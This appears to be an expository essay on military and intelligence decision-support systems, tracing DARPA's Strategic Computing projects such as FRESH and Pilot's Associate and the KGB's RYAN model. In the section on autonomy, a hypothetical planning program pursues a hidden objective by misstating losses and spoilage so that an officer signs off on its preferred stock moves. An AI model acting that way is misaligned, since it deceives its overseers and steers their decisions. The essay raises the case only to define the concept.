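# Human-directed decision-support systems in defence and intelligence, and how they differ from autonomous machines

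## What decision support is, and three things called autonomy

A decision-support system is a computer system that gives people information, forecasts or recommendations for a decision they make themselves. Armed forces and intelligence services use many of them to schedule ships, order spare parts, warn of attacks, and list people and buildings that a commander might strike. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first ones to the 1970s, when most ran on large decision trees (branching series of questions in which each answer determines the next). The best known today is probably Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with machine learning. Many of these systems are secret, hardly anyone fully understands the larger ones, and mistakes in them can kill. Much the same is true of the machines people call killer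 robots, so people easily confuse the two.

Those machines are usually called autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 conference panel at which Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, explained how they differ from decision-support systems. She said that software inside a weapon can connect its data processing to the use of force, while a decision-support system needs a person to act on its output.

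A decision-support system can describe, predict or recommend, according to Blanchard and Bruun's (2025) study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Describing means filtering and flagging relevant information, predicting means forecasting events such as enemy troop movements, and recommending means nominating a target or proposing the best course of action. One system may do one or all of these. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its observations on its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, gives the example of a vehicle. A description labels it an armoured fighting vehicle, a prediction gives 85 per cent confidence that it is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and a recommendation proposes hitting it with long-range artillery.

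An analyst can often check the description by looking at the picture. The prediction adds claims about whose tank it is and what it threatens, which the picture may not show. The recommendation adds a judgement about what is worth doing, and a program needs some measure of better and worse to rank the options. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer on the panel that Woodcock reports on, thought current systems were much better suited to improving awareness of a situation than to suggesting actions. He also thought people were much less of a safeguard against errors once a machine selects the actions.

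The ICRC report acknowledges that decision-support systems do not "make" decisions, but adds that they often influence them significantly. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the machine helps, but they keep the term because it is common. It seems right to use it as the name of an arrangement, without assuming that the machine helps.

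### Which parts of a decision a machine can take over

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, divided a decision into three phases. A person or an organisation first searches its surroundings for conditions that call for a decision. Simon called this phase "intelligence", "borrowing the military meaning". The second phase, design, is inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and the third, choice, is selecting one. The division reached the designers of decision-support systems largely through *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971), which quotes it at length.

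Gorry and Morton asked of each phase whether anyone can write down a procedure for it. Where someone can, they call the phase structured, and a computer can take it over. Their example is stock control in a simple case, with steady demand and known costs. Some invented numbers show how it goes. A depot uses 1,200 filters a year, each order costs $50 to place, and storing one filter for a year costs $3. To find the problem, the program compares the stock with a reorder point, say 50 filters, or about two weeks' supply. To design the answer, it applies the textbook formula for the order size that makes yearly ordering and storage costs together as low as possible:

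Q = √(2DK/h) = √(2 × 1,200 × 50 / 3) = 200

Here D is yearly demand, K the cost of placing an order and h the cost of storing one item for a year. The formula returns a single number, which leaves nothing to choose between, so the program orders 200 filters. It has gone through all three phases without human involvement, but the people who picked the formula chose the goal of keeping costs low.

Few military decisions have a set procedure for every phase. When only finding the problem is hard, Gorry and Morton would have people and the machine search together and leave design and choice to the computer. When no phase has a procedure, the computer can only give access to data and display it usefully. In military practice, the machine often searches and designs, and an officer chooses. An early example is FRESH, an expert system for scheduling the ships of the US Pacific Fleet. It worked out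 which ships could replace one that had broken down, and the fleet's staff decided. Sherwood (1988), in the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*, held that such a program should support design and choice.

Simon's phases are harder to separate than this suggests, as he recognised, because each contains smaller decisions with phases of their own. A program that considers a thousand courses of action and shows a commander three has already discarded 997, so the commander chooses from a set the program selected. Similarly, Blanchard and Bruun argue that software for ranking targets influences which potential targets its users see and which ones they dwell on.

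### The targeting cycle

Armed forces have their own division of the work when the decision concerns an attack. They call it the targeting cycle, and its details vary from one doctrine to another. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions into four phases:

1. setting the overall goals of the targeting effort;
2. identifying targets, drawing up target lists and choosing the means of attack;
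3. carrying out the mission, in which forces find the targets and attack them;
4. assessing what the attack achieved.

In real operations the phases overlap and run back into one another.

Decision support can be used at every stage of targeting. According to Blanchard and Bruun, its role in setting goals is still mostly aspirational, although computer wargames may influence the goals indirectly. It is reportedly already used to identify targets. A program can nominate a person because his daily routine resembles that of people already under suspicion. Some commentators expect similar tools to improve estimates of harm to civilians. During the mission, software can track a target or show which weapons are available, and afterwards it can help assess the damage.

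An autonomous weapon system works only in the third phase. People do the earlier work by deciding in advance what types of target it may attack. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored profile of those types, and so applies the general decision to a particular vehicle or person. With decision support, the user makes the particular decision as well. Operators of some air-defence weapons can switch between the two arrangements. Decision support is not necessarily less important, because a false entry on a target list, if nobody catches it, can lead to an attack by any weapon, including one that a pilot aims by hand.

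### Three kinds of software

An expert system applies rules taken from human specialists to the facts of a case. Most of the rules have the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and a part of the program called the inference engine applies them. Suppose destroyer A has lost its sonar and destroyer B, of the same class, is idle two days away. Using the rule that a ship without sonar cannot hunt submarines, the engine concludes that A cannot do so. It adds this to the facts, and a second rule now applies: an idle ship of the same class within three days' sail can take over the task. The engine therefore proposes B. Because every step follows a rule that somebody wrote, the program can print the chain of rules behind its answer. Sherwood thought this indispensable, because no senior naval officer would accept a computer's recommendation without seeing how it was reached. The same facts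 always give the same answer, as they do in simpler rule-based aids such as the formula for an aircraft's range that Nadibaidze and colleagues mention. An expert system handles poorly any situation for which nobody wrote a rule.

To train a classifier, people label thousands of images "missile" or "not missile". The program turns each image into numbers, combines them through many layers of adjustable weights, and produces a score z, which it converts into a figure between 0 and 1 by p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares p with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In use, the more closely a new object matches the training examples labelled as missiles, the higher it scores. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives the same image the same score, which qualifies the ICRC's contrast between these probability-based systems and rule-based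 ones, which always return the same output for the same input. The larger difference is that no person wrote the classifier's rule, and nobody can easily work it out from the weights. A score of 0.85 can't be taken to mean that 85 out of 100 such objects are missiles unless testers have compared the scores with the truth in similar conditions.

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is also a trained network, but it produces text. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process with the longer text. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, then train it further on answers that people or automatic checks have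 rated. If a user asks for reasons, the model also generates those token by token, and they may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise these models to armed forces for briefings and draft reports. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose a munition for a target. If programmers connect a model to other software, its text can include commands that the software carries out.

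Large products combine these kinds of software. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir, uses trained models to find vehicles in images and to parse text. According to the company, it also alerts users when conditions they have written as rules are met, and answers questions in plain English, as Wood and colleagues describe. The kind of software does not determine whether a person or the machine decides, since a system with a few hand-written rules can fire a missile and even the most capable language model can be limited to drafting memos.

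### Three senses of autonomy

When people call a machine autonomous, they may mean that it works unattended, that it has autonomy of execution, or that it has an independent machine objective. People discussing military software switch between these meanings, though a machine can have any one of the three properties without the other two.

A machine works unattended when it carries out a task for a long time with nobody operating or watching it. For example, a program in a naval headquarters might collect readings from buoys every night, compute a forecast of sea ice and save it to a file. It might have run for six years, and the officer who installed it might have retired. The forecast still affects ships only if somebody opens the file and reroutes them, and it was the navy that chose to have the program forecast ice.

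Autonomy of execution is the ability of a system to produce an effect in the world with no human step between its output and that effect. A landmine has this ability. Suppose a sentry watches a mined track day and night but cannot disarm the mine or warn anyone off. When a truck's wheel presses the plate, the mine explodes. The mine was not unattended, but no human step came between the pressure and the blast. The mine has no objective beyond the purpose of the people who laid it. It also contains no computer, yet Blanchard and Bruun point out that some writers class landmines as autonomous weapon systems. Most real mines lie unwatched for years, which is perhaps one reason people so easily confuse autonomy of execution with unattended operation.

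An independent machine objective is an outcome that a system works to bring about though no responsible person set it or would endorse it. A hypothetical planning program can advise a supply officer but cannot move stock itself, and she is present whenever it runs. During training, it has acquired the objective of keeping as much stock as possible in the northern depot. When the southern road is bad, the program overstates losses there. When engineers repair the road, it instead understates how much food spoils in the north. The officer finds each recommendation sensible and signs it, and her approval is how the program achieves its objective. A mistaken formula could also skew advice northwards, but its errors would not change with the circumstances to keep favouring the same depot. Formal tests for such objectives exist, but they are harder to apply than this example suggests.

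The stock-control program described earlier has two of these properties, since it works unattended and places its own orders, but its objective is still the depot's. A proxy objective, which is a separate matter, is a measurable quantity that a system is built or trained to improve in place of what its owners want. If the depot's managers had told the program only to cut storage costs, it might have let the filters run out, and the fault would have been in their instruction.

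Writing on military systems mostly uses "autonomy" to mean autonomy in execution. Blanchard and Bruun use this sense to compare weapons with decision support, which is reasonable for a study of who applies force. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition of artificial intelligence as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". This causes no problem for sorting military systems by type, which is their purpose, but it rules out the supply officer's program by definition, although whether such a program could exist is a question of fact.

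Decision-support systems can be autonomous in the sense of working unattended. On paper they lack autonomy of execution, because a person must approve their output before it takes effect, but this distinction means little if the person approves whatever appears on the screen. The third sense concerns the outcome the software works towards, which the definition of decision support leaves open.

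## Planning aids for commanders from the 1980s to the 2000s

FRESH, the ship-scheduling program described above, came out of Strategic Computing, a research programme that the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993. Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts its cost at just over $1 billion. DARPA wanted computers that could see, understand speech and reason, so it funded work ranging from new chips to military prototypes.

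DARPA included the prototypes partly to persuade Congress to fund the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to fund the underlying technology and see what uses emerged. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would pay only if it could see what a commander would get for the money. Cooper prevailed, and *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that launched the programme, promised two advisory systems and a vehicle that would act alone. The advisory systems were Pilot's Associate, for combat pilots, and Battle Management, for the commander of an aircraft carrier battle group. The vehicle was the Autonomous Land Vehicle.

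### What DARPA wanted the machines to do

People would give the Autonomous Land Vehicle a destination, some limits on its route and a mission such as reconnaissance. It would then plan its own route across up to 50 kilometres of country, drive at up to 60 kilometres an hour, change the route when its sensor data didn't match the map, and identify and report targets on arrival. The vehicle would have autonomy of execution over its driving, since nobody would approve individual turns, but its objective would come from whoever sent it. DARPA built only an unarmed test vehicle, although the plan lists "weapons delivery" among the missions that such machines could support.

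Battle Management would show the commander where everyone was, list the enemy's possible intentions in order of likelihood, propose courses of action and simulate the outcome of each. The commander would choose one, and the system would then write the operation plan, send it to the units concerned and watch for signs that the plan needed changing. DARPA also wanted the system to revise its own rules after every phase of an engagement, based on what had happened. The commander would still have made each choice, but the rules behind the system's advice could have changed since the previous phase.

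Pilot's Associate is harder to classify. DARPA presented it as a helper that would take over routine chores and leave tactics to the pilot, but the plan also had it start some actions "on its own" if the pilot had arranged this beforehand. For example, if enemy fire damaged a wing, it could reset the controls to the sensitivity that this pilot preferred. So even the plan gave one of the two advisers a little autonomy to act, within limits the pilot had set. It makes more sense to ask who controls each function than to classify the whole machine as either decision support or autonomous.

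DARPA promised that the advisers would show the reasoning behind their conclusions. Its plan contrasts expert systems, which can do this, with conventional programs that work as "black boxes". The Battle Management system had to explain both its ranking of enemy intentions and its assessment of each course of action. This requirement, which seemed easy to meet in 1983, was an early official version of the demand that Sherwood made of FRESH.

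Speed looked like the bigger obstacle. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's navigation would need about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, between 250 and 3,300 times the 30 to 40 million that the most powerful conventional computers of the time could manage. Battle Management needed fewer calculations but more knowledge, about 20,000 rules.

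### A broken radar in FRESH

DARPA soon split Battle Management into separate projects, one of them for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. Texas Instruments and a smaller company, BTG, built FRESH, the first of five expert systems planned for the headquarters. A Texas Instruments engineer asked the fleet's officers how they scheduled ships, then turned their answers into rules. The headquarters received new software every 45 to 90 days.

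Sherwood reprints several scenarios that a Navy laboratory in San Diego wrote for FRESH. In one, the cruiser USS *Worden* is about to leave Pearl Harbor for a passage through the Sea of Japan. The mission requires a surface-search radar, an air-search radar and a sonar. *Worden* then reports that its air-search radar has failed and rates its readiness for anti-aircraft warfare at 3.

On the Navy's scale 4 is the worst rating, for a ship that is not ready, and 3 means only marginally ready. Somebody at headquarters types in the fault report as soon as it arrives. FRESH compares the rating, r, with a threshold, t, that the staff have set for the ship's main missions, and issues an alert if

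r ≥ t

With the threshold t set at 3, *Worden*'s rating of 3 is enough to trigger an alert. Sherwood describes the comparison in both directions, but only this one fits a scale on which 4 is worst, and the daily list of alerts did contain the ships rated 3 or 4. The staff could change the thresholds before any run. They had set none for secondary missions, which did not much interest them, so a fault that affected only a secondary mission would not have triggered an alert.

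The alert would have gone into the summary that FRESH produced every day for the staff's morning meeting, which would have shown that *Worden* had a poor rating but not that its radar was broken. Sherwood complains that the staff knew "SOMETHING" was wrong but had to query FRESH to find out what, since a broken radar and missed crew training could produce the same rating. When he wrote, the staff were trying to have the reason added to the summary.

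An officer in this scenario might therefore ask how long the repair will take, which other cruisers in Pearl Harbor carry the same radar, and what USS *Halsey* and USS *Fox* are scheduled to do. The officer might also ask whether *Halsey*'s radar is working and how much fuel the ship has left.

FRESH can also propose replacements. The officer first sets the standard of anti-aircraft capability a substitute must meet. FRESH then ranks the candidates by how well they could do the mission, taking account of rules on time away from home. A ship could deploy for at most six months and then had to spend twice as long operating from its home port. FRESH also calculates the fuel cost of each ship's journey. On request, it explains the ranking and lists the operations a diverted ship would miss.

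If *Halsey* came first, the officer could accept this, send *Fox* because *Halsey*'s other work mattered more, or wait for the repair. FRESH could not order a ship anywhere. It could not even transmit a schedule that the staff had already approved. The Atlantic Fleet, which was considering adopting the program, wanted this feature added, and Sherwood estimated that it would take one person six months. This link would have saved typing and left the decision with the staff, as long as they still approved schedules before transmission.

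### How much FRESH achieved

The best-known figure comes from Roland and Shiman, who write that by 1987 FRESH took 90 minutes to do work that usually took the staff fifteen hours. They also say the Navy was routinely using it to monitor the readiness of its ships in the Pacific, and they conclude that Battle Management was a success. The Good Science Project, a research-policy organisation, repeats both the figure and this conclusion in a later history. But Sherwood, who had seen the system at work, called its operational uses "very limited" in March 1988.

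These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The routine monitoring was the daily alert summary, which Sherwood also names as FRESH's main operational use. But he judged the program against everything it was supposed to do, including producing five-year schedules for the whole fleet, which it did badly. It could produce a long-range schedule only after people had drawn up the quarterly ones by hand, which could take weeks or months. It also scheduled the ships in a battle group as if they followed the maintenance cycle of the carrier at its centre. Destroyers follow a different cycle, so Sherwood found the escorts' schedules hardly credible after the first year.

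Sherwood was much more impressed by FRESH's answers to "what if" questions. An officer could suppose that a cruiser dropped out and see the effect on other ships without changing the real data. He watched staff finish in minutes what had taken them hours. The Atlantic Fleet still did such work by hand, and finding a replacement could take several people a full day or longer, partly because they had to remember or look up what equipment each ship carried. They rarely explored hypothetical breakdowns and tended to wait until a ship had failed. Given how slow the manual work was, a reduction from fifteen hours to 90 minutes is quite believable.

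Nobody seems to have measured whether the fleet chose better ships with FRESH. Roland and Shiman don't specify which tasks took 90 minutes or how many trials produced that figure, and the Good Science Project draws on their book, so its figure isn't a second measurement. Sherwood mentions preliminary results in which FRESH matched the staff's quality, but he describes no test and states that he did not set out to prove the program effective. He was also a naval officer recommending that the Atlantic Fleet adopt it, so his complaints are more persuasive than his praise. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's book but later withdrew its support, and they never gained complete access to the agency's records. They judge the programme as a whole a failure, so they had no obvious reason to flatter this part of it. FRESH probably succeeded as a tool for looking up information and comparing ships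 quickly, but there is much less evidence that it improved the fleet's decisions.

The way the Navy tested FRESH helps explain both the good results and their limits. The developers had a test bed in a room near the operational headquarters. The test bed received the same data as the headquarters, but its builders isolated it so that it could not accidentally affect operations. Experienced officers used it and told the developers what was wrong. This was a sensible way to test the program on real messages without risking ships. The trial could show how fast FRESH answered and whether officers found the answers plausible, but not what following the advice would have done, because nobody acted on it.

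FRESH's data had worse problems than its rules. The database contained duplicates, blanks and errors, and its records of fixed equipment came from the first ship of each class. It therefore listed every *Spruance*-class destroyer with the equipment of USS *Spruance*, and when an officer asked what radar *Halsey*, a *Leahy*-class ship, carried, FRESH returned the radar of USS *Leahy*. According to the Navy office that kept the master equipment file, ships in a class might share at most half their equipment with the first one after five years of building.

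Wrong data was a problem for explanations too. If the database includes a radar that *Halsey* doesn't have, FRESH can print a flawless chain of rules that leads from that radar to the top of the list. An officer who reads it sees that the reasoning is sound, and may become more confident in a wrong answer. The officer could catch the mistake only if the explanation also showed where each fact came from, and if the officer knew that a record for a whole class of ships is a poor guide to an individual ship.

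Although people had written every rule, the whole system was difficult to check. The developers told Sherwood that they could hardly test any module fully, because users could ask it an almost unlimited number of questions. When an answer was wrong, the developers often could not tell whether the fault was in the program or the database, which nearly doubled the time a repair took.

A separate Battle Management system went to sea on the carrier USS *Carl Vinson* in 1986. After exercises that May, the Navy judged it useful and later sent an improved version on a six-month tour, although it still could not keep up with events in real time. The army's version was meant to cut the time needed to prepare a corps battle plan from three days to two hours. The two-hour figure was a target, so it is not directly comparable with FRESH's 90 minutes.

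### Pilot's Associate and its conflicting advice

An officer at Pearl Harbor could wait 90 minutes for a replacement ship, but a pilot under attack may have only seconds. In 1986, DARPA and the Air Force gave contracts for Pilot's Associate to two teams, led by Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft. Early studies had divided the work among five expert systems: planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing the situation, choosing tactics and communicating with the pilot.

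Lockheed's team demonstrated its version in a flight simulator in March 1988. According to the Good Science Project, it diagnosed and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. Dealing with the valve and deploying flares went beyond advice, so the prototype, like DARPA's plan, did not clearly separate advice from action.

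The program took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so it was six times too slow to keep up with a real flight. If advice on dodging a missile should take five seconds, the program would take thirty, and the advice might come too late. Nobody regarded this as a failure at the time, since much of the software was not running on the fastest machines available, and the planners expected suitable parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once, by about 1990.

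Faster computers could not settle disagreements between the five systems. Each had its own objective function, a numerical measure of success that a program tries to make as large as possible, and so they sometimes gave the pilot contradictory advice. Some invented scores show how this can happen:

| Action | Tactics system | Mission planner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away from the missile | 9 | 3 | 12 |
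| Hold course for the target | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The tactics system recommends turning away and the mission planner recommends holding course, though both are working correctly. Adding their scores favours the turn only if a point is worth the same on both scales. If the planner's points count double, the totals become 15 for turning and 18 for holding course, so the aircraft holds its course. The right weights depend on what the pilot is trying to do, and neither system has that information. People wrote both measures, so the conflict within the machine is between human purposes and does not give the machine an objective of its own.

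Lockheed's engineers responded with a "plan and goal graph", which links each goal a pilot might have to the plans that would serve it, and each plan to its actions. The program can then work backwards from actions to goals. If the pilot dives and turns sharply, the program searches for plans that contain those actions, finds "evade missile", and infers that survival currently matters more than reaching the target on time. It then shows the advice on evasion and holds back the rest.

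This spares the pilot from typing in a change of plan during a fight. It also introduces a new kind of error, because the same turn might be part of an attack from another direction. If the program infers the wrong plan, it may suppress advice the pilot needs, and the pilot won't see what is missing. A printed chain of rules would be little help in the few seconds available. The demand for such explanations came from headquarters, where people had time to read them.

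A second demonstration, in November 1989, added reasoning from imperfect sensor data and ran some of the software faster. The Air Force hoped to have a system ready for aircraft within about three years. By around 1991 it was clear that this would not happen. The program could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the resulting positions of the aircraft involved. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, the project's chief engineer and programme manager at the Air Force's Wright laboratory, wrote that year that it had often needed technology that did not exist. They wanted better methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modelling pilots. They also had no adequate way to verify a system built from expert knowledge. Roland and Shiman conclude that the project produced some useful components before it was cancelled.

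### The vehicle that drove itself

The Autonomous Land Vehicle did well in its early tests. In May 1985 it followed about 1,000 metres of road at the Denver test site of Martin Marietta, the company that built it. The journey took about 1,000 seconds, at a slow walking pace. Software looked for the edges of the road in pictures from a video camera, calculated the centre line and steered along it. For about 15 per cent of the way, the pictures seemed unreliable and the vehicle followed a path estimated from earlier ones. By 1986 it was travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, and in the summer of 1987 it chose its own route across open country and drove around gullies, bushes and rocks.

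According to the Good Science Project's history, a change in the light or a new shadow could make the vehicle behave differently from one day to the next. One demonstration relied on obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the demonstration road but failed in a car park. DARPA kept adding public demonstrations, and Martin Marietta's engineers spent months preparing for each one when they could have been testing new research. Passing the next demonstration had become a proxy objective, pursued in this case by people rather than by a machine.

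Takeo Kanade, a computer-vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the robotic vehicle project as "too much demo-driven" at a review in late 1987. DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988. The army had never seen much need for a robotic vehicle, whereas the Pacific Fleet had supplied officers, data and a room for FRESH. The vehicle's ability to act on its own gave it no military influence, because nobody wanted to deploy it. FRESH could only print lists, but the fleet used it in its daily briefing.

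### DART and the claim that it paid for everything

Strategic Computing added applications over time. The best known is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped American planners move troops and supplies during the 1991 Gulf War. Two companies, BBN and ISX, developed it with an Air Force laboratory and built a prototype in eight weeks.

A plan for moving an army is largely a large table of which units and cargo must leave from where, by what route, and when they must arrive. Planners mainly used DART to check quickly whether such a plan was feasible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan sends 30,000 tonnes of cargo through a port in five days, but the port can unload only 4,000 tonnes a day. Only 20,000 tonnes will be unloaded in time, and the last of the cargo will come ashore two and a half days late. A planner might send some of it through a second port, or delay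 a less urgent unit by a week, and then run the check again. Because thousands of entries depend on the same ships and aircraft, each change can cause a new delay elsewhere, so doing this by hand is slow. Planners still decided which units to delay, using DART to test the consequences.

Writers often repeat the claim that by 1995 DART had offset everything DARPA had spent on thirty years of artificial intelligence research. The usual references are a 2002 article by Sara Reese Hedberg in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and a 2004 article in *Military Review*, both written more than a decade after the war. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig attributes the claim to DARPA itself. Roland and Shiman give a more modest version, in which DART "is said to" have contributed enough to the war to justify Strategic Computing's spending on AI, but they don't identify who said so or show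 a calculation.

The claim of full repayment therefore traces back to the agency that paid for the research. It could still be true, because moving an army is so expensive that a small improvement could save a great deal. But calculating the saving requires an estimate of what the movement would have cost without DART. Troops had also been travelling to Saudi Arabia since August 1990, months before the prototype existed, so DART could affect only the later part of the build-up. DART was evidently useful, but the claim is best treated as the sponsor's estimate until somebody produces the calculations.

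### Deep Green

In the late 2000s DARPA returned to the harder part of Battle Management, forecasting how a commander's plan would turn out. Its Deep Green programme was named after Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A commander would sketch a plan on a digital map, and the software would simulate many ways it might unfold, combining the commander's options with those of the enemy. During the operation, the software would compare incoming reports with these simulated futures and update its estimate of how likely each one was. It would also warn the commander when a decision was approaching, but leave the decision to the commander.

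The forecasts could cover only the futures that the simulation had produced. If the enemy did something that appeared in none of them, the program could still divide its probabilities among those futures and rate one as the most likely. FRESH had a simpler version of the same weakness, because it could rank *Halsey* above *Fox* only on the basis of the ships and equipment in its database.

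## Intelligence systems that warn of attack or rank suspects

FRESH answered questions about the US Navy's own ships, so an officer who doubted an answer could radio the ship. Intelligence services ask about people who hide what they are doing, and their staff often can't check an estimate until events settle the matter. By then, somebody else may have acted on it. Planning aids propose actions, which people can argue about, whereas intelligence aids estimate what is true, such as the chance of an attack or the likelihood that a man is a courier. These estimates go to ministers and commanders who often don't know how they were made.

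### The KGB's measure of Soviet strength

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The Politburo approved one, and the KGB began using it in 1979. The main public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a report by an independent panel that advises the US president on intelligence. The government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The board called the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", but most historians drop the word for "surprise" and write RYAN.

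The model used a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The board never saw the individual elements, but it understood that they covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

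The program set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. The board gives these values:

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | a desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | the score the model produced by 1984 |
| 40 | the critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security |

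The formula is not public. A simple score of this kind would be a weighted average:

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here each r is Soviet strength in one respect, with the American level at 100, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union scores 120 for steel, 100 for warheads and 10 for computing. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give a score of 79, comfortably above the critical threshold. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give 48, which is close to the threshold, though neither country has changed. The weights are somebody's opinion about what wins wars, and nobody could test it on a war between two nuclear powers because none had ever happened.

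The board suspected that the model appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. They may have given more weight to a single number that seemed scientific than to a page of argument.

The program measured only power, so even a perfect result would not have been a warning of attack. To read it as one, the KGB's analysts also had to assume that the United States might strike if it ever became decisively superior. There was some evidence against this assumption, since the United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union. But no result from the program could count against the assumption.

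The low score may have been right, although a country can be very vulnerable to attack without anyone intending to attack it. American simulations that approximated the model suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives.

The released text also contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. However, the board found no sign that the model was connected to military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it. The model could not act on its own and only provided a number to a few leaders. The board judged it unclear how much that number influenced them.

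### What the KGB asked its officers to find

RYAN was also the name of an effort by KGB officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing to attack. In a 1981 speech, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that there was a "real risk of the outbreak of war". The National Security Archive (2018), an American research group, published the speech from the KGB's Ukrainian files. Andropov gave a special institute until November 1981 to work out what officers should look for. Its staff asked for more time but did not get it, and some officers in the field thought the resulting instructions were poorly conceived.

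Some of the signs were sensible, such as troop movements and work on missiles. Others were stranger. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) lists unusually full car parks at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their exhibits to safety. The officers were also to watch for big blood drives. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

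The London station duly sent Moscow a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters singled out in March 1984 as especially interesting. The same month the station sent a newspaper story about an exercise with cruise missiles as a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance". By the board's account, none of the political officers in London who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent. They complied anyway, and their reports reached Moscow without context and usually without a named source.

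Probability theory shows what went wrong with the blood donors. A report should change the odds of an attack according to this rule:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if attack is coming) / P(report if not)

Suppose a station is certain to find a blood campaign before a war, and has a 95 per cent chance of finding one in any ordinary month. A report of a campaign then multiplies the odds of war by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so it is almost worthless. An analyst in Moscow who believes the chance in peacetime is only 10 per cent will multiply the odds by ten. If he treats three similar reports as independent, he will multiply the odds by a thousand, which turns a suspicion of one in a thousand into an even chance. An officer in London could have told him that blood campaigns were routine in Britain, but headquarters had asked only whether there was one.

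The board concluded that the leaders' fear produced more reports, which increased their fear in a "self-reinforcing cycle". Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called it a "vicious circle", according to Nate Jones in Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence documents.

It seems well established that the question produced misleading reports, although most of the detail comes from one station. It is much less certain that the reports then frightened the leadership. Andropov gave his speech before the collection effort existed, so the reports can't have started his alarm. He also seems to have been less alarmed in private. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's Stasi, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

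Miles has the strongest evidence against the cycle. Many writers hold that RYAN almost caused a nuclear war in November 1983, during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, Miles argues that RYAN was still a research project at the time. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. The KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Miles adds that the story of a near-war depends heavily on Gordievsky, who later said that Soviet intelligence professionals didn't take the system seriously.

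An unfinished project seems inconsistent with a model that had been running since 1979, so there may have been two systems. Miles writes mainly about the list of signs and the software that was supposed to analyse it, while the board's figures describe a comparison of national strength. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, writes in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) that in early 1981 the KGB was already using a computer program several years old. If there were two systems, Miles has shown that the list of signs was not ready to trigger an alarm in 1983, but the effect of the monthly score remains unknown. The board found real military precautions during Able Archer, including a halt to almost all flights by some Soviet air units, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. It judged the Soviet worry genuine but admitted that it couldn't tell how deep the worry was.

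Later events are also evidence against a self-sustaining cycle. The monthly RYAN reports that Schaefer and colleagues describe continued until April 1989, but according to the board, the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously by early 1985. When the acting head of the London station raised the subject in Moscow that January, a senior friend answered with an expletive. If such reports were enough to keep the leaders frightened, their fear should have lasted another four years. More probably, the leaders' beliefs drove the collection of reports, which then gave them little reason to reconsider.

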